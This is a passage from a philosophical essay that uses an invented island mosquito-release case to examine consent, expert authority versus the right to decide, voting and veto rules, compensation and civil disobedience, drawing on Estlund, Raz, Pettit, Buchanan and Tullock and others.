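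Parry disagrees, because many rescues endanger innocent people. Suppose the five captives will die unless the rescuer uses a grenade, which has a 50% chance of killing a bystander. Suppose also that a rescue must save at least five lives for each innocent death it is expected to cause. If all five captives want to be rescued, the grenade saves 5 / 0.5 = 10 lives per expected death, which is enough. If two refuse, the figure is 6, but if three refuse, it falls to 4 and the rescue becomes wrong. The remaining two have the same claim to rescue as they would have had if they had been the only captives, though they might complain that they will die because the others refused.

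One could object that the captives who refuse have a duty to help save the others by agreeing. *Defensive Harm Consent and Intervention* denies that they have this duty in these cases. This is hard to accept if agreeing would be a small sacrifice for them, though it may be a great one for someone deeply committed to nonviolence.

### Version A of the island

In version A, where the disease threatens everyone, the scientists can truthfully tell the 3,000 objectors that the release would make them much safer.

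Soft paternalism gives the scientists little reason to override anyone, because they have time to correct misunderstandings and ask again. Taking a month to explain would result in less than one expected death.

Conly's argument is stronger against objectors who want above all to stay alive and have misjudged the odds. It is much weaker against someone who understands the odds and would still rather face a disease than a risk her neighbours impose on her, because she disagrees with the scientists about ends and not just means. A private foundation can't rely on the argument at all, since Conly wants governments to do the coercing.

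If the scientists give up the paternalistic reason, they have to leave out the benefit to the objectors, which is 27.9 of the 93 lives they expect to save. The discussion of thresholds already left it out when comparing lives saved with objectors killed, and Parry's power of exclusion explains why it should. Each further refusal therefore weakens the scientists' case, because it removes one person's benefit and adds one person whose risk they must justify. With 5,000 objectors, for example, they would expect the release to save 46.5 willing residents and kill one objector. The table shows how many objectors would make the release wrong at different thresholds.

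| Willing residents the release must save for each expected death of an objector | Number of objectors, out of 10,000 residents, that makes the release wrong |
|---|---|
| 3 | About 9,400 |
| 10 | About 8,200 |
| 100 | About 3,200 |
| 1,000 | About 440 |

So no fixed share of refusals determines whether the scientists may act. At a threshold of 10, they could go ahead even if four residents in five refused, which many people would find outrageous. That may be partly because the calculation counts only deaths and gives no weight to the islanders' claim to a say in what happens to the place they share.

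The calculation also assumes that all the objectors can validly refuse. If 600 of the 3,000 are small children whose parents refused for them, the release is expected to save between five and six of those children. The children have not excluded that benefit themselves, so the scientists could count it unless the parents have the authority to exclude it for them. Parents can refuse many things on a child's behalf, but doctors and courts don't usually let them refuse a blood transfusion that would save the child's life.

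## Knowing best and having the right to decide

Suppose the scientists on the invented island are right about everything. The release will probably end the disease, and the 3,000 residents who refuse have misjudged the odds. We would then know what is good for the island, but we would still have to work out who is entitled to choose. An islander can admit that the scientists know more than she does and still ask why that puts them in charge.

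### Legitimacy and authority

Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions through commands. He calls a state legitimate when the process that produced its commands makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce them. Suppose the island's government orders everyone to cover their water tanks so that mosquitoes can't breed in them. Authority would give residents a duty to cover the tanks because the government ordered it, while legitimacy would make it morally permissible for the government to fine those who don't.

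People can have reason to do what the law says even if the law has no authority. As Viehoff (2016) explains in *Authority and Expertise*, people have a duty not to murder, whatever the law says, and fear of punishment would give them a reason to obey even a highwayman. Authority adds to these reasons because it can create a duty to obey even a mistaken order.

Consent is an obvious source of such a power, but Enoch points out in *On Estlund's democratic authority* that hardly anyone has consented to the state's authority, even in a democracy. Governments need some other basis for their authority, and people have long been tempted to base it on superior knowledge.

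### The argument for rule by those who know

Estlund calls rule by those who know best "epistocracy". Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, traces the idea to Plato, who wanted philosophers to rule, and to a milder proposal by Mill, who would have given almost every adult a vote but educated people more than one. The argument runs:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by standards that don't depend on how anyone made them.
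2. A few people know better than the rest which decisions meet those standards.
3. If some people know better, they should have authority over the others.
4. So those few people should rule.

Objectors can't easily give up the first premise. If no decision could be better than another, they could say that they disliked the release but not that it was wrong. The second premise is also modest, since it doesn't claim that anyone is infallible or deny that people are moral equals. Upbringing and education affect how well people judge, but we can still owe everyone equal respect.

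Estlund rejects the third premise. He calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to conclude that someone has authority because she knows best: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He debated this in the online magazine Cato Unbound with the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that voters are irrational about economics. If knowing best gave people the right to rule, Estlund wrote, we could settle whether Catholics had that right just by deciding whether they were correct. He argued that this can't be how it works, and that replacing "Catholics" with "economists" doesn't improve the argument.

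Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that this is strictly a fallacy. Once someone states the third premise, the conclusion follows, so the problem must be that the premise is false. This correction is fair, and Estlund therefore has to explain why the premise is false.

### Acceptable to every qualified point of view

Estlund's explanation is that nobody has authority or legitimate coercive power over another person without a justification that all "qualified" points of view could accept. Crazy and vicious views don't qualify, so a Nazi's objection doesn't count, but many mistaken views do qualify. Even if the pope had a direct line to God, atheists could reasonably doubt it, so Catholic doctrine could not justify coercing them.

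Experts fail this test, in Estlund's view, because some qualified person will always doubt that they are the experts. He considers giving extra votes to university graduates. Education may well improve judgement, but American graduates were once overwhelmingly white, male, wealthy and Christian, and their shared biases may have done more harm than their education did good. In *Reply to Commentators*, Estlund (2009) adds that graduates may still differ from other people in ways nobody knows to check for. A reasonable person could therefore doubt that graduates as a group would decide better.

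Democracy has to pass the same test, since a majority rules over a minority. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, compares it to trial by jury. A jailer must not free a convict he believes to be innocent, and neighbours must not punish a man the jury has acquitted, even if the verdict is wrong. Verdicts have this force partly because trials tend to reach the right result. A coin toss would be just as fair, but nobody would owe its result the same respect. Estlund thinks democratic decisions bind people in a similar way, because discussion followed by a vote does better than chance, and this claim is acceptable to every qualified point of view. Some other procedure might be more accurate, but it would not be acceptable to all of them.

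He also thinks a procedure can bind people who never agreed to it, if it would have been wrong of them to refuse. He imagines a place without courts where some people devise a fair system of jury trials. Someone who wrongly refuses to accept its authority still has a duty to obey it. Estlund applies this argument only to authority, not to coercion or other invasive acts, so the scientists can't use it to justify the release, even if they think it wrong to refuse something that would save so many neighbours. The limit is needed because a woman who selfishly refuses to give blood to her sister has not consented to having it taken.

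### Majorities are bosses too

Caplan replied that majorities also order people about. In *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound), he argues that a panel of economists that stops a majority from imposing a tariff is mostly preventing the majority from bossing consumers around. He adds that if it is arrogant to rule others because you know better, it is even more arrogant to rule them when you don't. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound), he concludes that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us".

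This is right as a comparison between those two answers. Someone who had to take orders from one of two groups of strangers would sensibly choose the wiser group over the larger one. But Estlund thinks a majority's right to rule comes from a procedure that gives everyone the same vote and that every qualified point of view can accept, not from the majority's size. He doesn't object to bosses as such, as he explains in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses*, and denies only that knowing best makes someone a boss.

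Caplan also suspects that the argument is circular. If "reasonable" just means popular, the requirement will always favour the majority. He considers the average American's economic views at least moderately crazy and vicious, and asks how wrong a majority can be before it loses the right to rule on Estlund's view. Estlund can avoid the circularity because he disqualifies views for their content rather than for how few people hold them, but he has no precise answer to Caplan's question.

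Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a state in which almost everyone is a Nazi. Nazi objections don't count, so Estlund's requirement doesn't stop the few decent citizens from ruling. Estlund could accept this, and most people would probably agree with him, but he would be conceding that the few may sometimes rule because they know better. His disagreement with other epistocrats would then be about how bad the majority has to be.

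### Who counts as qualified

Enoch objects that Estlund barely argues for his requirement and that his decisions about who qualifies are "terribly ad hoc". Estlund admits that he offers little positive argument beyond an appeal to toleration, which is that it seems wrong to use state power on conscientious people if nothing they believe could justify it to them. He replies that answering objections can also support a principle, and that people can recognise clear examples without a general theory, just as Enoch can name some good consequences without a complete theory of the good.

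That reply works against Nazis, but it helps less on the island. Suppose one objector thinks the mosquitoes are part of a foreign plot, another thinks the marshes are sacred, and a third distrusts the scientists' model. Estlund's requirement presumably protects the third objector, and probably the second. But the scientists could call all three unreasonable, and Estlund provides no test that would prove the scientists wrong.

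Steven Wall argues that requirements of this kind do not meet their own standard. Billingham's *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification* illustrates the problem with the example of Andy, who believes that a law is legitimate whenever a correct argument supports it. Andy is neither crazy nor vicious, yet he rejects the idea that laws must be acceptable to all reasonable people. If every justification of power must be acceptable to people like Andy, no justification can rely on that idea.

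Estlund's solution is to treat people as qualified only if they accept the requirement, so Andy's objection doesn't count. This is consistent, but it disqualifies a decent man for holding a philosophical opinion that many other decent people share.

Another solution is that the requirement applies to laws and rulers, not to itself, so it only has to be true. Wall replies that this imposes a disputed moral view on Andy, which is what the requirement was supposed to prevent. Billingham, who defends a related theory on which citizens may accept the same law for different reasons, answers that respecting people's values doesn't require deferring to their beliefs about legitimacy. This solution seems better, since every account of who may rule, including Andy's, depends on some disputed claim. But it also means that Estlund's requirement isn't a neutral standard for planners and objectors, because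 planners who think like Andy will reject it.

Lippert-Rasmussen separately objects that if nobody can rule out a hidden bias shared by graduates, nobody can rule out one shared by the whole population. A country must have either equal or unequal votes, so he thinks an objection that applies to both can't defeat only one of them. Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, similarly argues that objections like Estlund's would be fatal to democracy and to every other plausible system.

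Estlund answers that extra votes, unlike equal votes, single some people out, so the others can ask, "why them and not me?" Lippert-Rasmussen notes that most people accept one such distinction, because they don't let children vote, even though an adult electorate might spend too little on schools. Estlund seems right that anyone who claims more power than others has to justify the difference. The example of children suggests that this is possible when the difference in judgement is large and almost nobody could reasonably deny it. That condition isn't met when scientists disagree with 3,000 adults about a risk.

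*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes the philosopher Jason Brennan as accepting that superior knowledge doesn't entitle anyone to power. He argues instead that incompetent people have no right to power over others. This could count against badly informed objectors on the island, since a veto for them would leave 7,000 neighbours with the disease. But even if the objectors had no right to a veto, the scientists would still have to show that they had the right to decide.

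Lippert-Rasmussen's own reason for rejecting the third premise applies even when everyone agrees who the experts are. Experts can choose better than other people and still get worse results, because they have worse options to choose from. Suppose the scientists' plan would save 93 lives with everyone's cooperation, but only 60 if they imposed it, because residents would keep inspectors out of their gardens. An island assembly might choose a slower plan that saves 80 and get the cooperation it needs. The assembly would then save 20 more lives than the scientists, even though it chose the worse plan. However, this reason doesn't protect objectors who are too few or too timid to obstruct the plan.

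### Following an expert for your own reasons

Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority gives experts a better case, because it requires an authority to serve the people who obey it. Peter (2019) explains in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise* that, on this view, an authority is legitimate over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following its directives than by using your own judgement. Its directives then replace your own weighing of those reasons.

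Replacing your judgement with an expert's might make sense even when you disagree. Suppose a resident can tell whether a well is safe 60% of the time, a chemist can tell 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 100 wells, they can expect to disagree on 42, with the chemist right on 36 of those and the resident on 6. If the resident follows the chemist only when they agree, she gains nothing from his knowledge, so she does best by setting her own opinion aside.

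Stephen Darwall objects that this confuses advice with authority. A financial expert may know how you should save for retirement, and you might do better if you treated her advice as an order, but that doesn't give her the right to order you to save. Raz accepts that expertise is not enough and says it must be combined with something else, such as a need for coordination.

Peter defends a version of this answer using Enoch's work on how people give each other reasons. Drivers have a reason to keep to the same side of the road, but no reason to prefer the left until someone chooses it for everybody. The choice triggers a reason that depended on it, whereas the financial expert points out a reason you already had. If covering the water tanks works only when all the islanders do it in the same week, an expert who picks the week could have authority over them in that matter.

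Raz later added that authority is justified only where acting correctly matters more than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker might choose better husbands than most women choose for themselves, but that gives her no authority over whom they marry. An objector could say that she should also decide for herself about the release. That claim is harder to defend than the one about marriage, because she can't decide about the island's insects without deciding for her neighbours too.

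### Finding the experts

On the service conception, an expert's authority makes up for the poor judgement of those who obey. Viehoff points out that it can't do so if they are just as bad at identifying the expert. Suppose a second man on the island claims to be a chemist but is right about only 30% of wells. If the resident can't tell the two apart and picks one at random, she can expect to be right (90 + 30) / 2 = 60% of the time, which is no better than her own judgement.

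Viehoff argues that citizens of a divided society usually have either no good reason to obey an expert or reason to obey different ones, so no expert has authority over all of them. This helps the objectors, because they don't have to decide whose point of view is qualified. The argument's weakness is that it depends on the facts, and it would no longer apply to a group of experts who built up a record so good that everyone could recognise it.

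Viehoff also distinguishes having authority because you are an expert from holding an office because you are one. If the islanders appoint an entomologist as health minister, she has whatever authority the office carries, and a fool appointed to the same office would have just as much. Her knowledge makes her a good candidate, but it doesn't itself give her authority.

Peter adds that experts often cannot settle political questions. Questions about abortion, climate change or social services involve facts and values that are hard to establish, and people can validly contest what the experts claim. On the island, an entomologist may know how far a mosquito flies, but that expertise does not settle whether the objectors in version B, who live beyond the reach of the disease, should bear two expected deaths to save 95 of their neighbours.

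Peter thinks that when expertise can't settle a question, legitimacy can come from people's accountability to one another. Two people in a dispute can appoint an arbitrator and treat the result as binding without believing that it shows who was right. But she also thinks a decision is illegitimate if it ignores robust expertise. A government that banned a release of male mosquitoes because it wrongly believed they bite would weaken its claim to decide.

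### Groups that give no orders

A private foundation could accept all of this but deny that it applies, because the foundation only opens boxes on a beach. It doesn't give orders, demand obedience or punish anyone. Estlund's requirement covers authority and coercive power, and Raz's account covers directives, so neither strictly applies to the release.

But releasing the mosquitoes can leave people with less choice than a government order would. A resident ordered to take a drug can refuse and pay the fine, while a resident who objects to the mosquitoes has to live among them. It would be strange to require less justification from the foundation because nobody could disobey it.

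Philip Pettit's idea of domination helps explain what is wrong. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that one person dominates another when he has the power to interfere in her choices and she has no means of checking it. Pettit thinks a slave is unfree even if his kindly master never interferes, because the slave can live as he likes only while the master remains well disposed. A foundation that may release mosquitoes whenever it chooses puts the islanders in a milder version of this position. This is true in both version A and version B, even before any mosquitoes are released.

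The foundation could end the domination and still go ahead with the release by submitting to a check that the islanders control. For example, the law might require a licence from a government that residents can vote out, and let a court hear complaints. An objector could still lose, but Pettit suggests in later work that people who lose under such institutions should be able to see the result as tough luck rather than the work of someone who has them in his power. Estlund doubts that democracy can keep people from being ruled against their will. He is probably right, but an outvoted objector, unlike the slave, can help to change the decision or remove those who made it.

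The foundation could reply that ordinary innovation also changes people's lives without their consent. Printers did not ask scribes for permission, and carmakers did not ask pedestrians before cars filled the streets. If that was domination, inventors dominate nearly everyone, and preventing it would stop most progress.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands every person's consent, but Pettit requires only a check. Courts and legislatures could control carmakers, set speed limits or close streets. Cars also spread over decades through many separate purchases, so people could see their effects in time to respond. Those checks were imperfect, and pedestrians often lost. By contrast, a court that rules against the foundation a year after the release can only award damages, because nobody can recall the insects. When people can neither avoid a change nor undo it, a check has to come before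 the act to be of much use.

A licence is not enough if the foundation controls the body that issues it. If the foundation pays most of the health ministry's budget, for example, the residents may have no more control than before. Where no suitable body exists, the foundation could help to set up an assembly and wait for its decision. On the island, each year of waiting would mean about ten more deaths, which is a serious loss. But if the foundation refuses to wait merely because it is sure of the answer, it is again claiming that knowing best entitles it to decide. It would have a better excuse if a plague were killing a hundred people a day and no assembly could meet in time. Even then, it would be infringing the residents' claim to a say and would owe them an explanation for what it had done.

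## Votes, vetoes and compensation

If the foundation waited for an assembly, the assembly would still need a rule for deciding. Even if the scientists knew best, that wouldn't entitle them to pick the rule either. A vote of 7,000 to 3,000 would approve the release under simple majority rule, but block it if the islanders required a three-quarters majority or unanimity.

### Unanimity and the price of holding out

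Under a rule of unanimity, every refusal is a veto. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell came close to recommending such a rule for taxes in 1896. According to *Knut Wicksell* (Thomas 2023), he wanted taxation to be like voluntary trade, in which nobody has to pay more for something than she thinks it is worth. Parliament would vote on each project together with the taxes that paid for it. Wicksell argued that if a project was worth more than it cost, there would be some way of sharing the cost that every party could accept. If none won unanimous support, he took that as the only possible proof that the project wasn't worth having.

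Wicksell expected this rule to make the state do more, because people would stop fighting useful projects once they knew nobody could overcharge them. He also wanted confiscatory inheritance taxes, since he thought there could be justice only among equals. He had good reason to combine the two, because a veto protects whatever people already own, however they came by it.

His claim about proof is too strong. Suppose ten households could share a well that costs £1,000 and is worth £150 to each. If they split the cost evenly, each gains £50. But if all ten must agree, one householder can refuse to pay and demand £350 in cash as well. The other nine would then pay £1,350 for something worth £1,350 to them, and he would take the whole gain. If two householders try this, nobody gets a well, even though it would have been worth more than it cost.

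In the chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making* in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock point out that when everyone must agree, the most stubborn person may hold out for the whole gain. As an example of a milder rule, they describe towns where the owners of 20% of the nearby property can block a change in how someone uses a plot of land. Getting agreement from 80% of owners is much easier than getting it from all of them, because an owner who turns down a reasonable offer may find too few others to join his protest and end up with nothing.

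Wicksell himself listed obstruction by a minority with a veto among the sources of political injustice. He settled for approximate unanimity, which *Wicksell, Knut* gives as three quarters or seven eighths of the votes. But a lower requirement also takes the veto away from people who aren't bargaining. An islander who thinks the release would desecrate her home doesn't want more compensation, but the rule treats her the same as a neighbour who does.

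Requiring unanimity also favours people who are content with things as they are, because everyone must agree to a release but nobody has to agree to carrying on without one. When many people hold a veto, one person's mistake is enough to stop a good project.

### How the best majority depends on the stakes

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, another chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock ask which voting rule a self-interested person would choose before she knew which side she would be on in later votes. She would weigh external costs, the losses that other people's decisions will impose on her, against decision costs, the time and effort of reaching agreement. External costs fall as the number of people who must agree grows, and reach zero under unanimity, when she can veto anything that would harm her. Decision costs rise with that number, very steeply near unanimity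 because of holdouts. The best rule is the one that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

The table gives invented figures for a town deciding about street lamps and about demolishing houses. A bad decision about houses does ten times as much harm as a bad decision about lamps. All figures are the expected cost in pounds to an average resident.

| Share that must agree | Decision costs | External costs, lamps | Total, lamps | External costs, houses | Total, houses |
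|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 50% | 2 | 10 | 12 | 100 | 102 |
| 60% | 3 | 8 | **11** | 80 | 83 |
| 70% | 6 | 6 | 12 | 60 | 66 |
| 80% | 10 | 4 | 14 | 40 | 50 |
| 90% | 20 | 2 | 22 | 20 | **40** |
| 100% | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The best rule is 60% for lamps and 90% for houses. The resident might prefer that the town had no power over houses at all. She would be better off that way if she lost only £30 because the town could never clear any houses, since she would lose £40 under even the best voting rule. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expect people to want stricter rules for decisions that affect their property or basic rights. They see nothing special about a simple majority, and doubt that 51% of voters is much better than 49%.

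The model depends on people not knowing which side they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock accept that it has little relevance to a society so sharply divided by class, race or religion that everyone can predict the coalitions. Version B of the island has a similar problem, because the 3,000 objectors know that the disease doesn't reach them. If the islanders had chosen a rule before anyone knew where the disease would strike, each would have expected the release to cut her risk of death as much as it does in version A, so they would probably have let 7,000 votes approve it. But that consent is hypothetical, and the objectors have actually refused.

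### The case for a simple majority

Rae, in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969), asked how many members of a community must agree before it imposes a policy on all of them. A person can be disappointed when a policy she opposes passes or when one she supports fails. If both are equally bad, she will want the rule that makes disappointment least likely, which is simple majority rule. Taylor later proved this in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (1969).

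If each member of a group of five is as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it, whatever the others think, and three votes are enough to pass it, any given member gets the result she didn't want 31% of the time. The figure rises to 38% if four votes are needed and 47% if the vote must be unanimous. Under unanimity, no proposal can pass against her wishes, but almost all the proposals she supports fail.

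The result can change if having an unwanted policy imposed is worse than missing a wanted one. In the group of five, requiring four votes becomes best once an imposition is more than one and a half times as bad, and requiring unanimity once it is more than four times as bad. So Rae and Taylor don't really contradict Buchanan and Tullock, who assume that people have much more to fear from an unwanted policy being imposed than from missing one they want.

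The result also depends on people's preferences being independent. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, find that, judged in advance, a simple majority is best for everyone if preferences are independent, but other rules can be better for everyone if preferences are correlated. People who live in the same valley or share a faith usually have correlated preferences.

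Other defenders of majority rule appeal to equal standing. Jeremy Waldron argues in *The Dignity of Legislation* (1999) that a majority vote gives each person's view as much weight as possible without giving it more than anyone else's. If the islanders required 7,500 votes, 2,501 people could defeat 7,499, so each "no" would count for about three times as much as each "yes". Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), adds that people disagree about justice and tend to see it in ways that suit their own interests, so no one can be confident of being treated as an equal if others have more say.

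This is a good reason for the 3,000 to accept losing a fair vote in version A, where everyone faced the disease and everyone would face the release. It is less convincing in version B, where the 7,000 are voting to protect themselves by imposing a risk on people who had none. An equal vote does not obviously make that fair. If two of three men in a lifeboat voted to throw the third overboard, he would have a serious complaint about the decision even though they had counted his vote.

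### Unequal stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. They agree with Christiano that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration, but deny that this requires equal votes when some people have far more to lose. In their view, the same principle explains why a town decides its own local affairs and why nobody else may decide where a person lives or what she believes.

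Proportional voting hurts the objectors in version B. If each person's vote is weighted by how much the release changes her risk of death, the 7,000 supporters have a combined weight of 95 and the 3,000 objectors have a combined weight of 2. Proportional votes protect a minority only when it has more to lose in total than the majority has to gain. For example, if the disease killed nobody and only kept each of the 7,000 in bed for one day, their combined stake would be about 19 years. Two expected deaths among the objectors, at 40 years each, would add up to 80 years, so the minority would win.

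Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that, if people vote for their own interests, a vote with suitable weights always selects the option with the greatest total benefit. The total can give extra weight to benefits for the worse off. They count this result in favour of their proposal, since it avoids cases in which one majority prefers A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. But a voting system designed to find the largest total won't reassure anyone who doubts that a large enough total can justify imposing a risk on someone.

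Someone also has to measure the stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that feeling strongly is not enough to earn extra power. Quadratic voting, the subject of *Voting Squared* (2015), lets people show how strongly they feel by buying extra votes at a rising price. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. If every objector on the island bought three votes and every supporter bought one, the objectors would win by 9,000 to 7,000. The rising price discourages people from exaggerating, but if the credits are real money, rich people can more easily afford extra votes.

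### Permanent minorities and forbidden decisions

Suppose five people divide a delivery of food by majority vote, so any three can decide who gets it. Three could take a third each and leave the other two hungry. But those two can offer one of the three a bigger share to change sides. When alliances shift like this, people who lose today have a reasonable chance of winning tomorrow, and a majority has some reason to treat them decently.

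If the same two people lose every time because of their language or religion, they have no such chance. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that strict majority rule then fails by its own standard of political equality, because members of a persistent minority have equal votes but not equal power. On the island, "you may win next time" would be a poor answer to the 3,000 if they had also lost the votes on the harbour, the school and the hospital.

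A higher voting requirement doesn't always help such people. It protects minorities large enough to block a vote, and it may also protect an injustice that a smaller minority wants to end. In the United States Senate, ending debate requires more than a simple majority, and opponents of civil rights laws used this rule to delay those laws for decades.

Another kind of protection is to exclude some decisions from voting altogether. *Voting Squared* points out that an unrestricted majority could take a minority's property, jail its members and stop them from voting. Christiano thinks a democracy loses its authority when it takes away people's basic liberties or their equal vote, because its claim to authority depends on treating them as equals. *When Should the Majority Rule?* accepts such constraints but argues for keeping them few, because special protections for powerful minorities can distort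 political competition.

A vote to confine the 3,000 objectors in a camp during the release would clearly exceed these limits. It is harder to say whether a vote to expose the objectors to a 1 in 1,500 risk of death would too. Councils approve roads and power stations that impose risks on people who voted against them, but that doesn't settle whether each person has a veto over risks to her own life.

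### Winners who could pay, and winners who do

Voting rules determine who wins, but the winners can still compensate the losers. Suppose a new port brings £10 million to shopkeepers and shipping firms and costs the island's fishing families £4 million. If the winners pay the families more than £4 million and less than £10 million, everyone ends up better off. Economists call a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off a Pareto improvement. If the winners pay nothing, the port is not a Pareto improvement, but it passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. The test requires only that the winners gain enough to be able to compensate the losers. Kaldor thought that whether the winners should pay compensation was a political question on which economists had no special authority.

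The Kaldor-Hicks test usefully shows that the port produces a surplus of £6 million, but the fishing families get none of it. Compensation they could have received does not help them, just as consent they would have given does not amount to permission. The usual defence of the test is that people who lose from one project will gain from others. This may be true when different people lose each time, but not when the same families lose their fishing grounds to the port, then to an oil terminal, and then to a marina.

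Money is also a bad measure of some losses. A rich family might demand £200,000 to leave its house and a poor family £20,000, because the poor family needs the money more. A planner who adds up these figures will tend to put the port where poor people live.

Actual compensation does much better. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock treat compensation as equivalent to unanimous consent, provided the payment is enough to get people to agree. In their example, a factory's smoke dirties the surrounding houses, and the residents pay taxes that go towards a new smoke filter for the factory. Everyone may well agree to this, but only because it assumes that the factory was entitled to make the smoke. If the residents had a right to clean air, the factory would have to pay them. People have to settle who is entitled to what before they can work out who should compensate whom.

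In version B, the objectors start without the risk, so the supporters should pay. If each objector would accept £2,000 to run a 1 in 1,500 risk of death, the total is £6 million, or about £860 from each supporter. That is a low price for reducing one's own risk of death by about 1 in 74. Anyone who took the money would have consented. The offer should go to everyone in the area that the disease doesn't reach, whether or not they have objected, because otherwise people would have a reason to object just to be paid.

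If an objector turns the money down and the release goes ahead, paying her still reduces her loss and makes the winners bear some of the cost of what they chose, but it doesn't turn her refusal into consent. Nozick pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that a payment that exactly covers someone's loss leaves the whole gain with the person who caused the loss. If the port pays the fishing families £4 million, they are no worse off, but in a voluntary sale they could have asked for part of the other £6 million. Nozick also noted that people would live in fear if others could do anything to them as long as they paid afterwards.

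Money cannot compensate for some losses. People killed by a failed release cannot receive it, though their families can. In 1980 the United States Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which the government had taken in 1877. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back. A holdout would accept a high enough offer, so the term doesn't fit people like the Sioux, though planners sometimes describe such people that way.

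### Who gets a vote

All these rules assume that everyone knows who belongs to the group. According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey derive a version of this from their own principle, under which everyone with something at stake should have some power and no one else should have any.

Who gets to vote can determine the result. Suppose the mosquitoes could fly to a neighbouring island with 5,000 people, all of whom oppose the release. If the neighbours vote too, the release loses by 8,000 to 7,000. The first island can't fairly settle whether to include them by holding its own vote, because the dispute is about whether its residents alone are entitled to decide.

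Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), argues that if everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it, then nearly everybody in the world should. Who is affected depends on which option wins, and the options depend on who is there to propose them. To be sure of leaving nobody out, we would have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Goodin accepts this as an ideal and treats compensating outsiders as one practical way to approach it.

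People can also have a great deal at stake in a decision without any right to vote on it, as Toscanini's musicians did, so the principle is more plausible if it covers only people who have a claim over what is at stake. The neighbours probably have a claim not to have someone else's insects sent into their homes, but a mainland company that sells mosquito nets has no claim to keep its customers.

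Future people can't vote, though an irreversible release may affect them more than anyone alive. Brighouse and Fleurbaey suggest that trustees should represent people who can't represent themselves, and that the whole electorate can act as trustee for future generations. They oppose giving parents extra votes, partly because it would be insulting to assume that people without children don't care about the future. This is sensible, but it doesn't give future islanders much protection. Supporters and objectors will both claim to be protecting their grandchildren, whether from a disease or from an experiment, and trustees can't ask the grandchildren what they want.

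### The consent of a people

Indigenous peoples have won a rule that requires outsiders to seek the consent of a whole group. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007 by 144 votes to 4, refers to "free, prior and informed consent". Consent is free if nobody coerces or manipulates the people, prior if they give it before a project begins, and informed if they know what the project involves.

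The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples sets different consent requirements for different actions. Article 10 forbids relocating indigenous peoples from their land without their consent and an agreement on fair compensation. Article 29 requires states to ensure that nobody stores or dumps hazardous materials on indigenous peoples' land without their consent. For other laws and projects, including mines and dams, Articles 19 and 32 require states to consult the people in good faith "in order to obtain" their consent. Neither article sets out what happens if they refuse.

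Governments and indigenous peoples disagree about whether this amounts to a veto. The United States, one of the four countries that had voted against the declaration, endorsed it in 2010 but said that the text called for meaningful consultation, not necessarily agreement. In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had held that large projects with a major impact on the Saramaka's territory require their consent. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on indigenous peoples' rights, denied that the declaration creates a general veto, but argued that a significant, direct impact on a people's life or territory creates a strong presumption against going ahead without consent.

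Anaya's reading fits the declaration's text best. A duty to seek consent in good faith must mean more than holding a meeting and carrying on as planned, but the drafters flatly prohibited acting without consent only for removal and hazardous waste, and used weaker wording elsewhere. The declaration is not a treaty, so its force depends heavily on national law and on courts such as the Inter-American Court of Human Rights.

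A people gives or withholds this consent as a group, through institutions it chooses. If the islanders were an indigenous people and their council approved the release after proper consultation, a foundation from the mainland would have satisfied the rule, even though 3,000 islanders still refused. The rule protects a people from outsiders much more than it protects members from their own leaders. A member who doubts that the council may speak for her must rely on the same arguments about majorities and their limits as any other citizen.

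### Breaking the rules in the open

People who lose a vote sometimes think that the procedure, or its result, is too unjust to accept. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. He thought it was normally justified in a nearly just society that still has some serious injustices, under three conditions. The injustice must be substantial and clear, such as denying a minority the vote. The protesters must already have appealed to the majority in good faith and failed. And if several minorities have equally good reasons to disobey, they may have to hold back or coordinate so that they don't together destroy respect for the law.

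Rawls also thought that protesters who break the law should be willing to accept the legal consequences, because this shows that they are sincere and still respect the law in general. He saw their protest as an appeal to the majority's sense of justice, meant to make the majority reconsider while leaving the decision with them.

If the islanders vote against the release, the scientists could protest by blocking the road to the assembly, handing out the names of people who have died of the disease, and going to prison for it. If the protest persuades nobody, the release still doesn't happen. Opening the boxes anyway would permanently take the decision away from the islanders. Doing so in front of cameras and then surrendering to the police would be more honest than a secret release, but it would impose the same outcome.

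The same distinction applies to objectors who lose a vote. Protesters who lie down in front of the trucks carrying the mosquitoes delay the release and make the majority look at what it is doing, while those who burn down the laboratory every time it is rebuilt are vetoing the majority's decision. The line is not always clear, because even a peaceful blockade would lead to about ten deaths on the island if it lasted a year. Protesters who can keep one up indefinitely are therefore doing more than asking people to reconsider.

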